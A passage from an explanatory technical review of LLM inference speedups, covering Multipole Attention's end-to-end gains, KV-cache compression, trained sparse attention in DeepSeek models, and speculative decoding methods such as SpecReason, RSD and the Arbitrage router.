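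*Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) supports the idea that skipped tokens matter. Its method samples tokens at random according to their attention weights, so even those with low weights can contribute. This did better than keeping only the top-scoring tokens on nearly every long-context task, possibly because the relevant information was spread over many tokens.

In both of Hooper and colleagues' benchmarks, the prompt makes up much of the context. The AIME problems described earlier have short questions and long answers, so nearly all their keys would be clustered online. The paper has no accuracy results for problems like these.

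### From faster attention to faster answers

Hooper and colleagues compared their code with FlashDecoding, a standard fast implementation of full attention. They obtained speedups of up to:

| GPU | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 2.5× | 4.1× | 4.5× |
| A100 | 1.3× | 2.1× | 2.8× |

These figures are for attention alone. A decoding step also has to read the weights, which Multipole Attention does not change. If attention takes a share f of the step and becomes s times faster, the whole step becomes

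1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The best result on each GPU then gives:

| Attention's share of the step | Attention 4.5× faster | Attention 2.8× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 70% | 2.2× | 1.8× |

In the earlier example of eight Qwen3-8B sequences with 32,768 tokens each, reading the caches takes 70% of the step. For a single sequence it takes only 22%, so the A100's speedup of 1.3 for a batch of one would make the whole step about 5% faster. Similarly, in Tang and colleagues' measurements, QUEST made attention 7.03 times faster but the whole model only 2.23 times faster, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits to make them quicker to read.

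Cluster updates also take up a larger share of the time at shorter contexts. Hooper and colleagues report that the updates add 3–4% of full attention's running time at 128,000 tokens on the A6000, and 5% on the A100. An update involves only the last block, so it takes about as long at 16,000 tokens, where full attention takes roughly an eighth of the time. There the updates would take about a quarter as long as full attention on the A6000 and 40% as long on the A100. On the A100, attention could then be at most 2.5 times faster, even if everything else took no time. Updating less often would help, but the model would have to compute exact attention over more unclustered tokens.

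The method does not speed up prefill, where clustering the prompt adds 13–15% to attention time. It also does not save memory, because the full cache has to stay available. The centroids add about 6% to the cache's size, which in the Qwen3-8B example would reduce the number of full-length caches that fit on an H100 from 13 to 12.

Hooper and colleagues have not built the method into a serving program, and a prototype's speedups may be smaller when measured against well-tuned software. In *MOIRA*'s tests, QUEST's attention was slower than a current implementation of full attention. There seems to be no published independent test of Multipole Attention's speed or accuracy.

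Faster steps also save less time if the model takes more of them. In *Lil*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five sparse attention methods, including QUEST, on mathematics problems with three small models. Answers were up to 90% longer than with full attention, because the models repeated content to reconstruct what they had lost or kept checking an answer they had already found. A 90% increase would reduce a 2.2-fold speedup per step to a 1.2-fold speedup per answer. The study did not include Multipole Attention, which might avoid the problem because it keeps a rough version of every token, but Hooper and colleagues do not report answer lengths. Sparse attention does not always lengthen answers. In *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026), none of the D-LSA designs measurably lengthened the reasoning of two recent models.

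### Smaller caches

Another way to reduce reading is to store each token in fewer bits, which also frees memory. The Berkeley group's *KVQuant* (2024) compresses keys and values to a few bits per number and treats unusually large numbers separately. Tomar and colleagues' later XQuant stores the input to each layer instead and recomputes the keys and values when attention needs them. In models where every query head has its own key and value, this halves storage even before compression. With compression, XQuant uses up to 7.7 times less memory than a 16-bit cache, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text. A variant that stores only the differences between successive layers reaches a factor of 10. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra arithmetic may slow generation on current chips. Models whose query heads share keys and values need an additional compression step,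 because their layer input can be larger than the cache it replaces.

### Models trained for sparse attention

Multipole Attention works on a finished model without further training, so the model has not been trained to handle missing or averaged tokens. Developers who can train the model can instead adapt it to sparse attention, as DeepSeek (2025) did with an existing model in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. A small component, the lightning indexer, scores all earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the weights of full attention, using 2.1 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor with full attention. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

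*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models, which also shrink the cache. They learn to merge each run of consecutive tokens into one entry. Some layers select the most relevant entries, while others merge much longer runs and attend to all the resulting entries. The latter keep a coarse view of the whole text, much as the centroids do in Multipole Attention, but the model learns how to make the summaries. Apart from a window of recent tokens, it does not need the original keys and values. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is one tenth the size of V3.2's.

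*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a model trained with sparse attention from the start. The model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 147,456 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Learned sparsity also seems to preserve accuracy better in long reasoning. In *NOSA* (2025), methods that moved the cache out of GPU memory without retraining the model lost substantial accuracy on reasoning tasks, while methods that learned their sparsity during training did better. Multipole Attention has the advantage of needing no training, but the amount of training that learned sparsity requires may be falling. *Full Attention Strikes Back* describes a way to convert a full-attention model to sparse attention in about a hundred training steps. The converted model matched the original's 86.67% on AIME, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

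## How does Arbitrage decide when the larger model is needed?

ETS and Multipole Attention reduce how much cache a model has to read. A system can also read less by having a smaller model, which has fewer weights, write the easy parts of an answer, but it then needs a way to identify those parts. In *Arbitrage* (December 2025), Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues train a third model to predict when the larger model would do better.

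### Speculative decoding

Arbitrage grew out of speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small draft model writes a few tokens, say five, one at a time. The larger target model then checks all five in one pass, processing them together as it would a prompt. It reads its weights and cache only once, so checking five tokens takes about as long as writing one.

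The software accepts a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the probability the target model gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. If p is larger than q, it always accepts the token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the target model alone.

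If every token has the same chance α of acceptance, one pass over γ drafted tokens produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is 3.7 tokens, so the target reads its weights and cache 3.7 times less often. Its arithmetic rises by a factor of 1.6 because the work on rejected tokens is lost, but a memory-bound chip has arithmetic to spare. In Leviathan and colleagues' tests, an 11-billion-parameter model ran two to three times faster.

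*QuantSpec* (Tiwari, Xi and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley group, uses the same model to draft and to check. The model drafts with 4-bit weights and the upper four bits of an 8-bit cache, then checks the draft using all eight bits, so drafting needs no separate cache. About 90% or more of the drafted tokens passed the check. Generation was up to 2.5 times faster, though the tests used long prompts and outputs of at most 90 tokens.

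### From tokens to steps

Checking drafts token by token wastes many good reasoning steps, because the same step can be written in many ways. *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the equation 9/s + t/60 = 4, which a model could also write in typesetting code or with a new symbol in place of t/60. These versions are equally useful, but the token check is likely to reject a draft in one form if the target model strongly prefers another.

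Even if each token has a 90% chance of being accepted, a step of 50 tokens passes intact only about 0.5% of the time. Yet a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model can match the meaning of more than half the steps of a 32-billion-parameter model, according to *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025).

SpecReason judges whole reasoning steps. The small model writes a step, and the large model scores its usefulness from 0 to 9 and rewrites it if the score is below a threshold such as 7. Scoring requires one pass over about 70 new tokens, which takes about as long as generating one or two tokens. Pan and colleagues tested SpecReason on reasoning models and got answers 1.4 to 3.0 times faster than with the large model alone. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 9.0% under the same token limit, partly because the system generated fewer unnecessary tokens.

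*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, RSD, that uses a PRM as the judge instead. By default, RSD keeps a drafted step if the PRM scores it at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the target model generates the step. With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter target, RSD scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 85.6% for the target alone, and used nearly 4.4 times fewer FLOPs. As the ETS experiments showed, savings in FLOPs can differ a lot from savings in time.

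RSD did less well on open-ended prompts, where Liao and colleagues had no suitable PRM and used a scorer trained on complete responses. RSD's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 18.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the target model alone. Unlike speculative decoding, neither RSD nor SpecReason guarantees the same output distribution as the target model.

### Calls that bring no better step

Maheswaran and colleagues found that most of RSD's calls to the target model don't improve the step. They scored the draft's and the target's versions of each rejected step with the same PRM. Over a wide range of thresholds, the target's version scored higher only about 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the target's step was no better than the one it replaced. When RSD sent 70% of all steps to the target, it therefore regenerated about 40% of all steps without improving them.

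The paper gives two reasons. The PRM sometimes gives a correct step a low score, and the target then writes much the same step again. On the hardest problems, the two models may make the same mistakes. An error earlier in the solution could also lower the score of whatever either model writes next.

In practice, RSD simplifies its own theory by applying the same threshold everywhere. Liao and colleagues prove that a threshold on the draft's score gives the best expected score for a limited number of target calls, but the threshold in the proof depends on the context. A step that scores 0.6, for example, is worth replacing only where the target is likely to do much better.

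### The advantage and the oracle

Arbitrage is based on the difference between the two models' scores. If s_d is the PRM score of the draft's step and s_t that of the target's step from the same context, the target's advantage is

Δ = s_t − s_d.

An ideal policy, called the oracle, escalates a step to the target only when Δ exceeds a threshold. The table compares RSD at a threshold of 0.7 with the oracle at a threshold of 0.1 on four hypothetical steps.

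| Step | Draft score | Target score | Δ | RSD keeps | Oracle keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | draft, 0.90 | draft, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | target, 0.50 | draft, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | target, 0.95 | target, 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 | target, 0.38 | draft, 0.40 |
| Total | 2.40 | 2.75 | | 2.73 | 2.75 |

RSD calls the target model three times and gets a total of 2.73. The oracle calls it once and gets 2.75, the same total the target would get by writing all four steps. Changing RSD's threshold would not help, because any value high enough to reject step 3 also rejects steps 2 and 4.

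The oracle can't save time itself because it needs the target's version of every step to compute Δ. It serves as an upper bound and a source of training data.

### Training the router

The practical version uses a router, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose only inputs are the context and the draft model's step. The router estimates the probability that the target model's step would score higher, and the system escalates to the target model if that probability exceeds a threshold. The router replaces RSD's PRM at inference time, so it adds no scoring pass.

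To train the router, Maheswaran and colleagues took 30,000 mathematics questions, had both models continue from the same points, and scored the results with a process reward model (PRM). For the Llama models, the larger model did better on 38% of steps. They discarded some of the other examples to balance the two classes, because a router trained on the unbalanced data missed half the steps that needed escalation. They also labeled each earlier step with the model that wrote it, since repeated escalations suggest a difficult passage. The router starts out as a small PRM, and each pair of models needs its own router.

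The router learns whether the target would do better but not by how much, so it may rank a nearly certain gain of 0.01 above a likely gain of 0.3. The team tried dividing the advantages into four or ten levels, but these versions ranked steps slightly worse.

### Results

Maheswaran and colleagues tested pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500 and on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. In each pair, the draft was either a smaller model or a compressed copy of the target. When both methods kept the same share of drafted steps, Arbitrage was more accurate than RSD at nearly every setting.

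The paper gives latency results for two pairs of Llama models, each on one benchmark. At equal accuracy, Arbitrage was up to 1.62 times faster than RSD on MATH500, where the draft model was a 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter target. It was up to 1.97 times faster on OlympiadBench, where the draft model had 1 billion parameters and the target had 8 billion.

A rough estimate shows that such speedups are plausible. Suppose the target takes one unit of time per step and the draft takes c. The draft writes every step and the target rewrites a share e of them, so the average step takes c + e. A 4-bit draft reads a quarter as many bytes of weights as the target, so c is about 0.25. If RSD escalates 70% of steps, the average step takes 0.95 units. Without the useless 60% of those escalations, it would take 0.53 units, which is 1.8 times faster. With the smaller draft, c is about 0.125 and the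 speedup would be 2.0.

The estimate leaves out the router and the time the target needs to process what the draft has written since the target's last turn. That processing should be quick, and measurements in *Speculative Thinking* (2025) confirm this.

By the same estimate, RSD with the 4-bit draft takes only 5% less time than the target alone, and above 75% escalation it is slower than the target. Arbitrage's speedup over RSD can therefore be larger than its speedup over the target alone. The comparison with the target is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to use Arbitrage.

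The hardware setup also makes it hard to apply the result to a real service. Each model had its own A6000 GPU and the batch size was one, so while one model ran, the others were idle. RSD had the same limitation, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. With many users, other requests could fill the idle time, but large batches would also change the relative speeds of the models. The models were instruction-tuned rather than trained to write long chains of thought, and Liao and colleagues counted an average of only 18 steps per answer with similar models on MATH500.

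### A weak ranking that works well

The rank correlation between the router's scores and the true advantages is only about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Even so, the router's accuracy curves are close to the oracle's.

Maheswaran and colleagues observe that most advantages are close to zero, with a long tail of large positive ones. This probably explains much of the discrepancy. The order of the many steps near zero strongly affects a rank correlation but hardly affects the answers, as long as the router identifies the steps where the target does much better. The router correctly classified 73% of the steps that needed escalation and 70% of those that did not.

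By a rough calculation, a router with these accuracies should have a rank correlation of about 0.3, so something else must be lowering the actual correlation. Perhaps the router mainly detects difficult steps, where the target may do much better or much worse than the draft.

The closeness of the curves is also less impressive where the two models are similar. Every policy matches the draft model's accuracy when it escalates nothing and the target model's when it escalates everything, so the curves must meet at both ends. The Llama pair with 1 and 8 billion parameters is a better test because the gap between the models is large. With this pair, the router's accuracy rose quickly toward the target's as it escalated more steps, while RSD's stayed near the draft's over a wide range of escalation rates.

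### What the oracle leaves out

Maheswaran and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the number of target calls, the oracle's rule gives the highest total PRM score, but the proof assumes that the choice at one step does not affect the scores of later steps. In a real solution, correcting an early mistake can change everything that follows, so a small advantage early on may be worth more than a large one near the end. SpecReason addresses this with an option that makes the large model write the first few steps, because they often set the plan for the rest.

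The oracle also depends on how the PRM scores quality. If the PRM scores a wrong step higher, the router learns to favor that step too. The accuracy results partly check for this because they count correct final answers, but they cover only mathematics, where good PRMs exist. SpecGuard, a method from *From Tokens to Steps* (2026), replaces the PRM with signals from inside the models, including their confidence. *ConfSpec* (2026) also relies on confidence. It measures its speed against the target model alone, and its baselines include SpecReason but not Arbitrage.

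### Dividing work between whole solutions

In April 2026, several researchers who worked on Arbitrage, though not Gholami, applied a similar idea to whole solutions in *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026). An expensive model first writes 16 solutions to a problem. In each of nine further rounds, the software forms groups of four solutions, and a model combines each group into a new solution. A cheap model handles the groups whose token probabilities indicate high confidence, and the expensive model handles the rest. The method needs no PRM.

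This reduced API costs by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3 compared with using the expensive model throughout. With GPT-5 mini as the expensive model and the open model GPT-OSS-20B as the cheap one, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 95.4% at $0.50 per problem, compared with 94.2% at $0.89 for GPT-5 mini alone. The most aggressive settings with GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points. The baseline is very expensive because methods of this kind can generate 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer.

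An experiment in *Squeeze Evolve* bears on the oracle's assumption about later steps. When the stronger of two Qwen3-4B models wrote the initial solutions and the weaker one combined them, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 88%, compared with 65% when the roles were reversed. The experiment concerns whole solutions, but if the same holds within a solution, a router should call the larger model more readily at the start. *Squeeze Evolve* leaves the division of work within a solution to future research.
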